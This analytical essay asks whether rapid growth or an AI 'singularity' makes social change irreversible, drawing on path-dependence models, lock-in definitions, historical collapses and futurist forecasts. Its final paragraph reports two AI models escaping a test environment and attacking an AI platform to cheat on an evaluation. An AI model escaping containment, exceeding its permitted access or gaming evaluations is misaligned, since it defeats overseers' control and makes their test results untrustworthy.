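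Without positive feedback there would be no second stable state. If +*x* becomes −*x*, so that change provokes resistance, each push has exactly one resting point and society returns when the push ends. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a similar objection to two prominent scenarios in which AI gradually and irreversibly takes power away from people. The scenarios include only feedback that makes the danger worse, and leave out the political conflict and organised opposition that might slow or reverse it. It is fair to ask anyone who predicts a permanent change to account for such opposition, although the objection does not show that the opposition would succeed.

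### Early chance that becomes permanent

An outcome is path-dependent if it depends on the order of earlier events, including small ones. The economist W. Brian Arthur showed how such events can decide which technology a society uses. In the model of Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, buyers arrive one at a time to replace worn-out equipment with technology A or technology B. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but they arrive in random order. Each technology also improves as more people adopt it, which economists call increasing returns. For a buyer who prefers A,

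$$\text{payoff of A} = a + r\,n_A, \qquad \text{payoff of B} = b + r\,n_B$$

where *a* is larger than *b*, *n* counts the earlier adopters of each technology, and *r* is the improvement that each adopter brings. This buyer switches to B when B's lead in adopters exceeds (*a* − *b*)/*r*. Buyers who prefer B follow the same rule in reverse.

Suppose a buyer's natural preference is worth 9.5 units and each earlier adopter adds one. Until either technology leads by ten adopters, all buyers follow their own taste, so each adoption is equally likely to move A's lead over B up or down by one. Once either technology leads by ten, even buyers who would naturally prefer the other choose the leader, and the lead can only grow. This happens after 100 adoptions on average. If the first three buyers all prefer A, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 65%.

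Reversal gets more expensive with every adoption. When A's lead has just reached ten, a subsidy of one unit is enough to bring back the buyers who prefer B. After a hundred more adoptions, the subsidy has to be over 100 units. Faster adoption shortens the time in which a small subsidy would work. The market takes ten years on average to settle on one technology at ten adoptions a year, but only about five weeks at a thousand a year, and few parliaments could pass a subsidy that quickly.

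The winner need not be the better technology. Arthur suggests that steam cars might have surpassed petrol cars with equal development, and that petrol gained its decisive lead in America between 1896 and 1898. He also calls the QWERTY keyboard inefficient, though the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis later disputed the evidence. In the published version of the model, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), Arthur concluded that ordinary taxes and subsidies cannot easily change such a path.

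The result depends on returns continuing to rise. If the improvements level off, both technologies can survive. If adoption makes a technology more expensive, as when hydroelectric companies run out of good sites for dams, chance events average out and the market divides predictably.

A government may be able to reverse a choice that no individual can change. Arthur's simplest example is an island where drivers first choose a side of the road at random and soon all use the same one. No driver gains by switching alone, and a small payment to switch would have little effect. But Sweden moved all its traffic from the left to the right on a single day in 1967.

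### Losing the means or the will to choose otherwise

Arthur's buyers may all wish they had the other technology, but none of them can bring it back alone. A society can also be locked in because the people who could change it don't want to. MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) considers rulers who keep society as it is indefinitely. They never change their minds, but they could, so a definition of lock-in that requires change to be impossible would not count their society as locked in.

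MacAskill prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. It counts a feature of society as locked in at a given time if the feature's long-run outcome was notably uncertain before that time and is much less uncertain afterwards. The definition covers the unwavering rulers, and also a society that is certain to reach some state but has not yet done so. MacAskill accepts that the definition is imprecise, since people can disagree about how large the fall in uncertainty has to be.

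For the claim about growth, a feature of society is best called locked in if it would persist even when people had good reason to want something else, because they could not change it or could no longer come to want the change. A state that controls every army and every school might prevent both the change and the desire for it. Persistence alone is too weak a test. A country may keep the same calendar for centuries because it suits everyone, and could change it if it stopped suiting them.

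*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) models how a group can lose the ability to change its mind. It defines lock-in as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief and simulates *N* agents, both people and AI, who learn from one another. If λ₁ and λ₂ measure how far the people and the AI trust each other, the threshold is

$$(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2 = 1$$

When the left side of the condition was 0.9, the group's belief moved towards the truth, but at 1.1 it settled on a false value in every simulation. With 101 agents, a trust of 0.1 in each direction is enough to reach the threshold. The condition does not include economic growth, so this kind of lock-in could happen in a stagnant economy.

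### Why an unforeseeable change need not last

Vinge's wall across the future limits what people can know before a change, but a change they failed to foresee may still be reversible. In July 2024, for example, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers without warning, and nearly all of them were working again within two weeks. A change that people did foresee can also be hard to reverse. Scientists have predicted global warming for decades, yet some of the greenhouse gases that cause it will stay in the air for centuries.

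Arthur's model also separates irreversibility from unpredictability. If all buyers have the same taste, the first one picks whichever technology is better at the start and everyone else follows. An observer could predict this result with certainty, but it would be just as hard to undo as an unpredictable one.

Under Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's definition, lock-in makes the long-run future easier to predict. Someone can consistently believe that people before a singularity cannot tell which outcome it will lock in, and that people after it can. But the inability to predict the outcome beforehand is not evidence that people will be able to identify it afterward.

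### Why irreversibility makes waiting valuable

Uncertainty does matter when someone has to decide whether to take an irreversible step. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed this problem in 1974, and Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates their model. An owner can develop a piece of land now or later, cannot undo the development, and will learn in the meantime what the land is worth in each use. If *P* is the future value of preserving the land and *D* the future value of having developed it, the ability to wait and learn is worth

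$$E[\max(P,D)] - \max(E[P],E[D])$$

where *E* means the average over all the possibilities. The first term describes an owner who learns the values and then chooses. The second describes one who has to choose on the averages alone. The difference is never negative, because information cannot make the best choice worse.

Suppose a wetland has an equal chance of turning out to be worth 100 or nothing, and a port built there would be worth 60. The wetland is worth 50 on average, which is less than the port. But an owner who waits to learn the wetland's value can keep it if it is worth 100 and build the port if it is worth nothing, for an average of 80. Waiting is therefore worth 20, and building now makes sense only if it brings in at least 20 more in the meantime.

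In the same example, the cost of reversal becomes "prohibitive" at 40. If removing the port and restoring the wetland cost 10, building too early would cost only 5 on average. If removal and restoration cost 20, building too early would cost 10. At 40 or more, nobody would bother to remove the port, so building too early would cost the full 20, just as it would if removal were impossible.

Arrow and Fisher's argument assumes that information will arrive whether or not anyone develops the land, as Hanemann (1985) notes in *Quasi-Option Value*. If people can learn what a technology does only by using it, waiting teaches them nothing and a small trial may be better. Delay can also cause irreversible losses of its own. In the OECD chapter's example of climate policy, acting early commits unrecoverable money, but acting late adds irreversible warming. Arrow and Fisher's result therefore favours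 keeping open whichever choice would be harder to recover, which does not always mean delaying.

### Irreversible for whom, in what respect and for how long?

A weaver who loses their trade at 55 may never earn a good wage again, even if the town recovers within a generation. The town may also regain employment without regaining the craft. Sunstein argues that some losses are different in kind from anything that might replace them, so a gain elsewhere does not count as a recovery. Calling a change "irreversible" often includes a judgement too. Manson (2007) distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word, and asks whether each only describes a change or partly evaluates it.

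The period over which recovery is judged matters just as much. Buhr and colleagues quote two definitions from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Under the earlier one, a change is irreversible if natural recovery takes substantially longer than the change itself took. The later one compares recovery time with the period of interest. If a boom changes family life in five years and the effect fades over thirty, the change is irreversible under the earlier definition, but not under the later one if the period of interest is a century. The earlier definition would make almost any sudden change irreversible merely because it was sudden, so a fair test of the growth claim has to set the period independently of how fast the change happened.

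It also has to separate the rate of growth from the level that growth leaves behind. If *g* is the continuous growth rate of output *Y*, then

$$\ln Y(t) = \ln Y(0) + \int_0^t g(s)\,ds$$

The level of a quantity such as output reflects all its past growth, so it does not fall just because the growth rate does. If an economy grows by 30% a year for ten years and then stops, its growth rate is lower than before the boom, but its output is still 13.8 times as large. If it then shrank by 3% a year, it would take 86 years to return to its old size. But people have to produce output again every year, so a war or an epidemic could cut it much faster. Written knowledge is easier to keep, and a larger population may last for generations.

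If the level causes the lasting change, as it did on Kurzweil's lake of lily pads, the growth threshold is unnecessary, because an economy growing at 3% a year would reach the same level after 89 years. The threshold matters only if reaching that level quickly makes the change harder to undo, for example because a technology dominates its market before anyone can correct the choice.

The claim can now be stated in a form that evidence could count against. If gross world product grows by more than 30% a year for at least three years, a named feature of society will change, and for the next fifty years no coalition of governments will be able to restore it for less than a tenth of a year's output, even if growth returns to 3%. If output had reached the same level by growing at 3% a year, governments could have restored the feature for less than that. Other numbers would work, but the claim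 needs specific ones. Whoever makes the claim must also name the feature in advance, because someone can find a permanent change after any fifty-year period, whether growth was fast or slow.

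## Whether crossing a growth threshold makes change irreversible

Kurzweil calls the singularity irreversible without naming anything that would prevent a return. Compounding is the most obvious candidate, and it suggests the following argument:

- Fast compounding soon makes the new economy far larger than the old one.
- People and institutions come to depend on the new economy.
- Anyone who goes back to the old way of life starves, or loses out to those who did not go back.
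- Society therefore cannot return.

### How soon a new economy dwarfs the old one

Suppose a new economy, perhaps one run mostly by machines, starts at 1% of total output while everything else grows by 3% a year. If the new economy grows at a yearly rate *g*, the ratio of new output to old after *t* years is

$$\frac{1}{99}\left(\frac{1+g}{1.03}\right)^t$$

| Growth of the new economy | Years until it equals the old one | Years until it is 99% of the total |
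|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70 | 140 |
| 30% | 20 | 39 |
| 100% | 7 | 14 |

This arithmetic holds for as long as the growth rates last. But any lasting difference in growth rates eventually gives the same result, so a higher threshold only makes it happen sooner. A dwarfed economy may also be healthy. If the new economy grows at 30%, the old one will have grown by almost 80% by the time the new one catches up. Farming now accounts for only about 4% of world output, but farmers grow far more food than when nearly everyone farmed.

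Defenders of the argument can reply that the two economies would compete for the same land and energy. If machine-run companies could pay ten times as much for electricity, they would price out older factories without attacking anyone. This is a good reply wherever the highest bidder can buy everything. But governments can set scarce resources aside, as they do with national parks, so the outcome depends on who controls those resources as well as on the relative size of the economies.

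### Dependence and its weak points

People can come to depend completely on a technology without fast growth. Factories began making ammonia from the nitrogen in air in 1913. Over the following century of ordinary growth, people came to rely on synthetic fertiliser, and crops grown with it now feed roughly half the world's population. Giving up synthetic fertiliser suddenly would cause mass starvation.

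Fast growth could even leave people less dependent for a while, because forgetting takes time. A bookkeeper whose job went to AI three years ago could probably still do it, but after thirty years most people who knew the work would have retired. The best reply from those who think society cannot go back is that companies scrap equipment and close training courses much sooner than people forget. Three years of 30% growth would also more than double output, and by then pension funds and governments might have made promises they could keep only with the larger economy.

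A system can still fail when people depend on it. Around 1200 BC, the armies of the eastern Mediterranean needed bronze, which is made from copper and tin. The two metals rarely occur together, so rulers relied on long-distance trade. In *Collections*, a survey of the collapse that followed, the historian Devereaux (2026) thinks this reliance helped trouble in one state spread to its neighbours. Dependence may therefore keep people from choosing to go back, but also make a collapse that forces them back more likely.

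### Who gave up farming, and who tried to give up industry

Farming is the best example of a change that the world as a whole could not undo. About 4 million people were alive when everyone foraged, compared with 8.3 billion now. Even if the land could feed ten times as many foragers as it did then, only about one in 200 people today could live by foraging.

Some groups did give up farming. The Moriori descended from Polynesian farmers who reached the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand, around 1500. Their crops would not grow in the cold, so they lived on seals, fish and birds, and by the late eighteenth century they numbered about 2,000. In 1835 about 900 Māori arrived from New Zealand with guns and seed potatoes, killed about 300 Moriori and enslaved the rest. The Moriori had lived without farming for three centuries in isolation, but their way of life did not survive the arrival of better-armed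 farmers.

On the North American plains, the Cheyenne gave up their maize villages during the eighteenth century to hunt bison on horseback. Leaving farming benefited them because horses, which Europeans had brought to the continent, made hunting far more productive. A new technology can therefore make an older way of life competitive again. But neither the Moriori nor the Cheyenne case shows how billions of people could make such a change.

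Farming also became irreversible while growth was too slow for anyone to notice in their lifetime, with output doubling only about once every 900 years. A general return to foraging became impossible because of the number of people farming had come to feed, not the rate of growth. A defender of the threshold claim might reply that farming economies still grew about 250 times as fast as foraging ones, and that competition depends on relative speed. This is reasonable, but it supports a threshold set relative to rivals rather than a fixed figure such as 30%.

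Industrial economies have so far recovered from every disaster. US output fell by about a quarter between 1929 and 1933 and was back above its 1929 level by 1936. Japan's output halved in 1945, then passed its wartime peak in the mid-1950s. Both countries still had engineers and manuals, and Japan could also buy machines and borrow ideas from countries the war had damaged less.

Cambodia came closest to deliberately abandoning an urban, commercial economy. In 1975 the Khmer Rouge emptied the cities, abolished money and sent almost everyone to work the land. Within four years, between 1.5 and 2 million people had died, around a fifth of the population or more, and Vietnam's army had overthrown the government. Hunger contributed to the deaths and a stronger neighbour ended the regime, as the argument that society cannot go back predicts. But the Khmer Rouge also executed people in huge numbers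 and worked others to death, so the case does not show how much harm a peaceful return would do.

Industry's record of survival is only about 250 years long. Roman prosperity had lasted for perhaps two centuries when it began to fail.

### What disappeared with the Roman economy

In *Quantifying Roman Economic Performance by Means of Proxies* (2014), the archaeologist Andrew Wilson finds some evidence that both population and income per person grew between about 50 BC and AD 150. Contraction or collapse followed in the western Mediterranean and north-western Europe in the fifth to seventh centuries. Wilson considers any estimate of Roman income per person worthless, because almost none of the figures it requires are known. Historians therefore use physical evidence preserved in the ground, under the sea or in ice.

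Pottery gives the clearest evidence of lost skills. The historian Bryan Ward-Perkins writes in *A Return to Prehistory?* (2005) that potters in Britain stopped using the wheel in the early fifth century, and that nobody brought it back for almost 300 years. He doubts that changing taste explains this, since a wheel is simply a quick way to make thin-walled pots. There were presumably too few customers left to support specialist potters. The royal burial at Sutton Hoo contained a plain wheel-made bottle among the gold and silver, probably as a prized import, though a peasant in Roman times might have owned a better one.

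Robin Fleming's history of the period describes other skills as largely disappearing from lowland Britain, including smelting, plank making, quarrying and tanning, according to Boston College's *School Notes* (2021). Ward-Perkins judges that southern Britain did not regain the economic complexity of its pre-Roman Iron Age until about 700. The western Mediterranean kept some coins, towns and industries, but he thinks the former Roman lands did not match the quality, quantity and reach of Roman pottery again until perhaps the fourteenth century.

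Lead pollution in Greenland ice can be dated more precisely. Roman smelters released lead when they extracted silver from ore, and some of it fell on Greenland. In *Lead pollution recorded in Greenland ice indicates European emissions tracked plagues, wars*, McConnell, Wilson and colleagues (2018) continuously melted a long ice core and took more than 21,000 measurements, dated to within a year or two. Emissions under the early empire were nearly four times as high as in the last decades of the Republic. They plunged when a plague, probably smallpox, broke out in 165, three centuries before the last western emperor lost his throne. The first major recovery came in about 750.

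The lead record follows mining and silver more closely than the whole economy. It also represents regions unevenly, because winds carried pollution to Greenland up to five times as effectively from some German mines as from the main mines of southern Spain. A new index, which counts how often the lead in peat bogs matches the chemical signature of known ores, gives a broadly similar picture for Europe. Delile, Dendievel and colleagues (2026), in *Rise and spread of lead-silver metallurgy deciphered from peatland archives*, found that the index reached its first major peak in the early Roman period, fell in late antiquity and the Early Middle Ages, and rose again from about 1000. But in one bog in the French Massif Central, the index was higher in the Early Middle Ages than under Rome, so the decline was not universal even within western Europe.

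Shipwrecks are the least reliable evidence. *Developments in Mediterranean shipping and maritime trade* (Wilson 2011) catalogues 1,646 datable wrecks, with fewer than a third as many from the second century as from the first. Yet the empire was at its height in the second century, and Roman pottery found on land suggests that trade held up, with African exports rising. Wrecks from this period may be harder to find because barrels were starting to replace amphorae, the clay jars for wine and oil whose mounds usually lead divers to a wreck. Archaeologists have also searched little of the North African coast. The evidence for a later decline in trade is more convincing, because very few wrecks date from 700 to 1000 and the pottery on land also shows a major downturn by the seventh century.

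Rome therefore shows that a large region can lose an advanced economy for centuries. But it is weak evidence about fast growth, because if output had risen as much as lead pollution over two centuries, it would have grown by only 0.7% a year. The decline also wasn't worldwide. Constantinople remained a great city, and while Britons were making pots by hand, China under the Tang dynasty was rich and inventive.

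The best reply in defense of irreversibility is that Britain's economy returned to an Iron Age level, but its society did not. In the seventh century, people in Britain were turning to Christianity, many spoke a new language, and their rulers admired Rome. But this makes the change irreversible only in the sense that all change is, since no society ever returns exactly to an earlier century.

### Losing writing in Greece and tools in Tasmania

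The Bronze Age collapse was worse for Greece than the fall of Rome was for most of the West. Between about 1200 and 1180 BC, nearly all the palaces that ran the Greek economy fell, and by about 1170 the Hittite empire in Anatolia was gone. Murray, in *Demographic and Domestic Economic Change in Early Greece*, estimates that the Greek population fell by 40–60% from the late thirteenth to the late eleventh century BC and then grew steadily. Halving over two centuries means shrinking by about 0.35% a year, slow enough that many people may have seen only a few bad decades.

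These numbers are very uncertain. Surveyors of the Southern Argolid, in the Peloponnese, found 27 definite sites from the late Bronze Age and only one from the early Iron Age, which would suggest a much larger fall. But Murray warns that how people settled, farmed and threw away pots affects how many traces they left, and scattered herders may have left fewer than villagers did.

Greece also lost its writing, according to Oxbow Books' description of a history of the period. When literacy returned, the Greeks adapted an alphabet from the Phoenicians, who lived on the coast of what is now Lebanon. Devereaux writes that the Phoenician cities of Byblos and Sidon had escaped destruction, and that the states of Egypt and Mesopotamia declined without collapsing. Writing therefore survived in other regions, and the Greeks could recover it from them.

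Rising seas cut Tasmanians off from their neighbours in Australia around 12,000 years ago. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2004) argues that over about 8,000 years they lost several useful technologies, probably including bone tools, fishing spears, nets and warm clothing. He attributes the losses to the small number of people who could learn from one another.

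In Henrich's model, every learner tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few lucky or gifted learners surpass it, and a larger group contains more of them. The average change in skill from one generation to the next is

$$\Delta \bar z = -\alpha + \beta(0.577 + \ln N)$$

where *N* is the number of learners, α measures how far a typical copy falls short and β measures how much copies vary. Skill improves only if *N* is above a critical size:

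$$N^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 0.577}$$

The critical population size is about 1,700 people for a skill with α/β equal to 8, and about 4,600 for a harder skill with a ratio of 9. Perhaps 4,000 people lived in Tasmania when Europeans arrived, so in this example they would keep the easier skill and gradually lose the harder one. This loss can happen without a disaster or an earlier decline in the economy.

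The anthropologist Dwight Read objected in 2006 to the model's assumptions and to the parameter values it requires, and Henrich replied that Read had misunderstood several of the assumptions. Later critics argued that such models link population to cultural complexity only under implausible conditions, and that the link doesn't fit much of the evidence from archaeology and living societies. People may copy their parents or friends instead of the island's best toolmaker. Some of the losses also have simpler explanations. For example, people might have stopped fishing because hunting seals was more productive. Tasmania is good evidence that isolated societies can lose technologies for thousands of years, but much weaker evidence that small populations were the cause.

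In all these cases the loss was local, and recovery usually drew on people elsewhere. A worldwide economy has no outsiders to help it recover. Losing a skill everywhere is very unlikely, because copies of most knowledge exist in many countries. But if a catastrophe did destroy a technology worldwide, rebuilding it could take much longer than it took Greece to regain writing.

### Fast growth that left little, and slow growth that left a lot

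Equatorial Guinea passed every growth threshold that writers on AI have proposed. After the country began producing large amounts of offshore oil, its economy grew by about 150% in 1997 alone, but it has shrunk in most years since the early 2010s. The boom paid for roads and public buildings, but the president who had seized power in 1979 governed before, during and after it. One small oil producer is limited evidence about the whole world, but world output has never grown at such a rate, so no worldwide case supports the claim that society cannot go back either.

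Permanent changes have often come without fast growth. At most a few thousand settlers reached New Zealand around 1300, and within about 150 years hunting had wiped out all nine species of moa, a group of large flightless birds. The settlers' economy was tiny, and no one could have foreseen the extinctions from growth statistics.

The United States built the first nuclear weapons in 1945, a year when its output fell slightly. The project cost about $2 billion, less than 1% of one year's US output. A country can give up its weapons, as South Africa did when it dismantled its six bombs around 1990, but the knowledge of how to build them remains. Writing began in Mesopotamia more than 5,000 years ago, when world output was growing by less than 0.1% a year. Greece later lost writing, but humanity as a whole never has.

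Growth could still make irreversible change more likely by bringing more inventions. Suppose each doubling of output carries a 5% chance of an invention whose effects nobody can undo. Over 70 years, an economy growing 3% a year doubles three times and has a 14% chance of at least one such invention, while one growing 30% a year doubles 26 times and has a 74% chance. The slower economy would face the same 74% chance by the time it reached the same size, which would take about six centuries. In this example, faster growth does not change the risk attached to each level of output, but it leaves less time to prepare for the next invention.

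### What advanced AI would add

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) focus on the loss of preparation time. They argue that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a few years, and that new weapons, AI-run autocracies and races for resources in space would force hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession. If events ran ten times as fast, the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis would shrink to 31 hours, but presidents would still need sleep and parliaments time to debate.

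This part of the case does depend on the pace of change, which gives a good reason to expect more mistakes. But a rushed decision is not necessarily permanent. A government could pass a bad law in an afternoon and repeal it a year later. MacAskill and Moorhouse explain why an outcome would last by pointing to ways of concentrating power and of locking in values, which they treat as separate dangers.

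Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make the fullest case that AI could make institutions last. Past regimes have usually failed because rulers died, successors wanted different things, officials disobeyed or foreigners invaded. AI systems as capable as people could remove the first three causes. A ruler or an assembly could write down its values in detail and train AI systems to pursue them. It could store the original systems, compare the working ones with them and replace any that had drifted. If AI also did the work of soldiers and police, the regime would not need human cooperation. The three conclude that such an institution could technically pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

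Keeping several copies of a file makes it much easier to preserve accurately. If each copy has a 1% chance of an error at a given position, a majority vote among three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time. With seven copies, it is wrong about once in three million times. Regular repairs can then keep errors from building up. A handful of computers could store and repair the copies in an economy that was not growing.

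The institution would also have to be safe from rivals, and fast growth could help with that. A country or company whose economy grew by 30% a year while the rest of the world grew by 3% could go from 1% of world output to half of it in twenty years. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also consider a world in which most of the great powers agree to set up such an institution together, which would not require crossing a growth threshold. Once the institution was in control, continued fast growth might even threaten it and make values harder to lock in, because each new technology could give an opponent a weapon that the founders had not foreseen.

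Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in history, but he counts lock-in among the weakest parts of his case. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he calls his treatment of societies that stay stable for billions of years "pretty hand-wavy". One reason for doubt is that voting among copies protects against random damage only if the copies fail independently, and a flaw in the original values would be in every copy. Perfectly preserved words can also become ambiguous. A constitution that protects "persons", for example, might not settle whether it covers a digital copy of someone's mind. An AI system could settle such questions as the society's founders would have wished only if its developers could give it goals that stay reliable in unforeseen situations, which they cannot yet do.

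Competition is a further difficulty, because if several powers survive, those that revise their aims may outgrow those that do not. Defenders reply that a regime can keep its aims fixed while changing its methods, so it need not fall behind. That seems right for a goal such as gaining territory, which a regime can pursue by any method that works. It is less convincing for a regime that wants to preserve a particular way of life, because copying a rival's methods could destroy that way of life.

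A regime would also have to be extremely reliable to last for millions of years. With a 1% chance of losing control each year, it would have about a one in 23,000 chance of surviving for a thousand years. To have a 90% chance of lasting a million years, it would need an average yearly risk of about one in ten million. No human institution has lasted long enough to show that such a low risk is achievable, so the argument that a regime could last that long depends on the engineering of systems that nobody has built.

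## How futurist writers use the idea

Futurist writers on the singularity usually argue from measurable trends, such as the price of computing, to changes nobody has measured, such as the transformation of human life. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) reports that the power of information technology doubles about every year and that the rate of "paradigm shift", or basic technical innovation, doubles every decade. He concludes that human life will change irreversibly. Anyone can check the claim about computing against price lists, but the claim about paradigm shifts depends on what counts as one, and Kurzweil offers no measure of the final transformation.

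Three questions expose this slide:

- What quantity is growing?
- What rate or level of it would count as the singularity?
- What could people not undo afterwards, and why?

Few definitions answer all three questions. In *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*, Danaylov (2012) quotes Kevin Kelly's version, in which the next five minutes bring more change than the last million years. This specifies a rate of change about a hundred billion times the average over those million years, but Kelly does not say how to measure change. The futurist John Smart expects a "permanent and irreversible" shift within 20 to 140 years, after which technology might develop by itself or surpass human minds. His definition does not explain why people could not reverse the shift.

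Ted Kaczynski, whose bombs killed three people in a campaign against modern technology, did give a reason why society could not go back. He wrote that people would come to depend on machines so heavily that turning them off "would amount to suicide". But he gave no growth rate, and people can also become this dependent in a slowly growing economy. Hall's 70–100% growth and Wang's count of extra doublings are more specific about quantity and rate, so statistics could show whether the world has reached them.

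### Setting dates

Kurzweil bases his dates on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. He argues that evolution speeds up because each stage produces tools for the next, and that technology continues biological evolution. Any single technology eventually levels off, but he expects a new one to take over each time, so overall progress stays exponential.

His best-known evidence is a chart called "Countdown to Singularity". The horizontal axis shows how long ago each milestone happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Two billion years separate the origin of life from cells with a nucleus, while 14 years separate the personal computer from the World Wide Web. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the number of years by ten, and the milestones fall close to a straight line.

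A straight line on this chart can come from the choice of events alone. Suppose someone lists landmarks from 8,000, 4,000, 2,000 and 1,000 years ago, and keeps halving the age. If a landmark is *x* years old, the gap to the next one is

$$x - \tfrac12x = \tfrac12x$$

The gap to the next event is always half the event's age, which gives a straight line on logarithmic axes. This pattern can appear even if the world has not sped up, as long as the list-maker names more events closer to the present. A chronicler with the same habit in the year 1000 would have found progress accelerating towards a climax at about that date.

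Kurzweil answers that the line does not depend on his own selection, because fifteen lists from different sources show the same pattern. This is a reasonable reply to a charge of personal bias, but it does not address any bias shared by the list-makers, who were all modern people looking back from about the same date. Modis, who collected the lists, has also said that two of them were not independent.

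Modis merged the lists into 28 "canonical milestones", whose dates are generally averages of clustered events. Merging events affects how fast history appears to move. Kurzweil's version of the chart treats the structure of DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy as one milestone, but listing them separately would put gaps of only a few years in the mid-twentieth century. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis faults Kurzweil for neglecting precise definitions, careful checks of the data and estimates of uncertainty. All three matter here because there is no rule for what counts as a milestone.

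Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, fitted an equation to the canonical milestones. He first turned each gap into a rate by dividing one year by it, so that a gap of 100 years becomes 0.01 milestones a year. The best fit for the rate *y* in year *t* was

$$y = \frac{2.054}{2029-t}$$

By this formula, milestones arrived about once every thousand years in AD 29 and about once a century in 1829. The curve is a hyperbola, although Kurzweil calls the pattern exponential. Korotayev's date for a separate list of milestones, compiled by the physicist Alexander Panov, is 2027. Both dates are close to the one in the 1960 doomsday equation.

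The equation accounts for 99.9% of the variation, but this close fit is weak evidence for 2029. The formula makes each gap between milestones about half of the time left until 2029, and list-makers tend to space milestones the same way relative to the present. Only the last few milestones can distinguish 2029 from 2002, when Modis first published his list, because 27 years change the age of a million-year-old event by less than 0.003%.

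The formula would also be hard to prove wrong. If a milestone fell in 1995, the formula puts the next ones in about 2011, 2020, 2024 and 2026. Candidates are easy to suggest, such as the mRNA vaccines of 2020, but without a rule for deciding whether those vaccines rank with the invention of farming, nobody can say whether the forecast has succeeded.

Korotayev thinks 2029 probably marks an inflection point, after which change will gradually slow, rather than an explosion. Modis fitted an S-curve to the same milestones and put the peak at around 1990, according to *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity*. The data therefore support an explosion, a turning point in 2029 or one that has already passed, depending on which curve someone chooses.

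Modis's alternative also has problems. In 2012 Modis argued that the milestones an exponential pattern requires were already overdue, and that a succession of S-curves is itself part of a larger S-curve that must level off. He also predicted that US economic growth would progressively slow from 2013, but it averaged about 2.4% a year from 2012 to 2024, up from 1.8% in the previous twelve years.

### What has happened to Kurzweil's dates

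Kurzweil bases his dates on projections of computing power, not on the chart. He expects AI to be able to do anything a person can by 2029, and people to merge with it by 2045. He kept both dates in his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*. He still held to them in September 2026, according to *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* on the Hungarian news site ma.hu.

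The increase in intelligence predicted for 2045 has been less stable than the date. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes Kurzweil as saying that the merger will multiply our effective intelligence a billionfold, but the ma.hu report gives a millionfold. If both figures measure the same thing, the forecast has shrunk by a factor of a thousand, or ten years of growth at one doubling a year. The newsletter *Halfway to the Singularity* reports that, by Kurzweil's own data, a thousand dollars in 2023 also bought only about a hundredth of the computing power he had projected, which is a delay of six or seven years at the same rate. A shortfall this large should normally push back the date, unless better software makes up the difference.

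Kurzweil deserves credit for one forecast with an exact threshold. In July 2026 he predicted that by 2032 we would reach "longevity escape velocity", the point at which science adds at least one year of healthy life for every year that passes (Gefen 2026, *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’*). The forecast includes a quantity and a rate, so health statistics could eventually test it. The scientists in Gefen's article were intrigued but far from convinced. The date has also slipped. Korotayev noted in 2018 that Kurzweil then expected people to become immortal by 2029.

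Kurzweil's overall record is hard to judge. He graded 108 of his own predictions from 1999 and found 89 entirely correct by the end of 2009 and another 13 essentially correct, meaning they came true within a few years. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* calls scoring his forecasts difficult and contentious. His 2005 book also said that nanotechnology would make almost any physical product from cheap materials in the 2020s, which is nowhere near happening. His date for human-level AI looks much better. It seemed extreme in 2005, but by late 2026 some forecasters expected AI to replace the best human AI researchers even sooner.

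### Announcing the arrival

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, applies the word to the present in *The Gentle Singularity*, a June 2025 blog post in which he wrote that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole from which nothing can return. The image suggests that society cannot go back, but Altman does not explain what would prevent it.

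Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, took the phrase to mean the point where AI begins to improve itself. Altman is more cautious, calling the use of AI to help build better AI only "a larval version" of self-improvement because the system is not rewriting its own code without people. Later in the post he describes progress as "one smooth curve" that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. This accurately describes an exponential curve, but such a curve has no boundary to cross.

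The post comes closest to describing a threshold when Altman imagines doing ten years of research in a year or a month, which is 10 or 120 times the usual pace. He says the rate of progress would then be "quite different", but not that this has happened or that it would mark the singularity. He expects people to adapt, with families and friendships much as before and each wonder soon becoming routine. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, welcomed the post but accused Altman of trying to reassure readers when, in his view, the default outcome is not fine at all. Altman does say that researchers still have to solve the problem of aligning AI with what people want. If that problem is unsolved, the history of people adapting to earlier technologies is a poor guide to how they will adapt to AI.

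In July 2026 Altman went further, saying on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". He again gave no threshold, so journalists supplied their own. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) described the milestone as technology that can improve itself. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (2026) described it as AI that surpasses humans. A system could meet either description without meeting the other. For example, software that is worse than people at most things might still improve itself.

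The interview came out days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson, a research director at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this was not the singularity, because the models were pursuing a task that people set and OpenAI could still shut them down. For a singularity, he would also want to see AI set its own goals and sustain itself. His test is useful because investigators could apply it to a particular incident, but it concerns control rather than growth.

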